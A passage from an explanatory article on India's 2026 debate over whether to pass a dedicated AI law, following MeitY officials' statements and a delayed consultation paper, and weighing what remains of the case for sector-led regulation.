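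On 3 July S. Krishnan, the IT Secretary and MeitY's most senior civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Krishnan explained that new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first problems, including deepfakes, but that newer threats might need more (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Krishnan gave no timetable and said that officials can only draft a law.

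On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, as a basis for future regulation. The consultation paper's planned subjects include safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and training for workers, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw also said that regulating AI would require technical tools as well as law, and that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks.

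On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change or set out duties for any sector. The consultation paper was now due "in the coming weeks", but it had still not appeared on 6 December, four weeks after the original deadline. That day Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had put it off because of developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the timing to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

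### What is left of the sector-led case?

The argument that existing law is enough has weakened most, because the government, its most important supporter, no longer makes it. The change of mind does not prove that the earlier policy was wrong, particularly as Vaishnaw gave no example of a harm that current law had failed to address. But the consultation covers gaps that critics of the sector-led approach had pointed to. Deepfakes, cyberattacks and psychological harm from chatbots cut across industries, and a bank or insurance regulator cannot do much about them.

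The argument based on regulators' expertise still largely holds. Nothing the government announced in 2026 suggests that the Reserve Bank is supervising credit models badly or that a new body would do better. The cost argument also holds, though exemptions and simpler paperwork can address much of it.

The case for flexibility is harder to judge. Krishnan credited rules made under existing law with handling AI's early problems, which is good evidence that they worked for a time. The ministry's reason for delaying its paper suggests that AI can change faster than even a consultation can keep up with. That could be a reason to wait, or to pass a short law that sets out who is responsible, what people can demand to know and who can impose penalties, and leaves the technical detail to rules that regulators can revise. Such a law would be much narrower than the EU's, and nobody yet knows whether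 the government is considering one.
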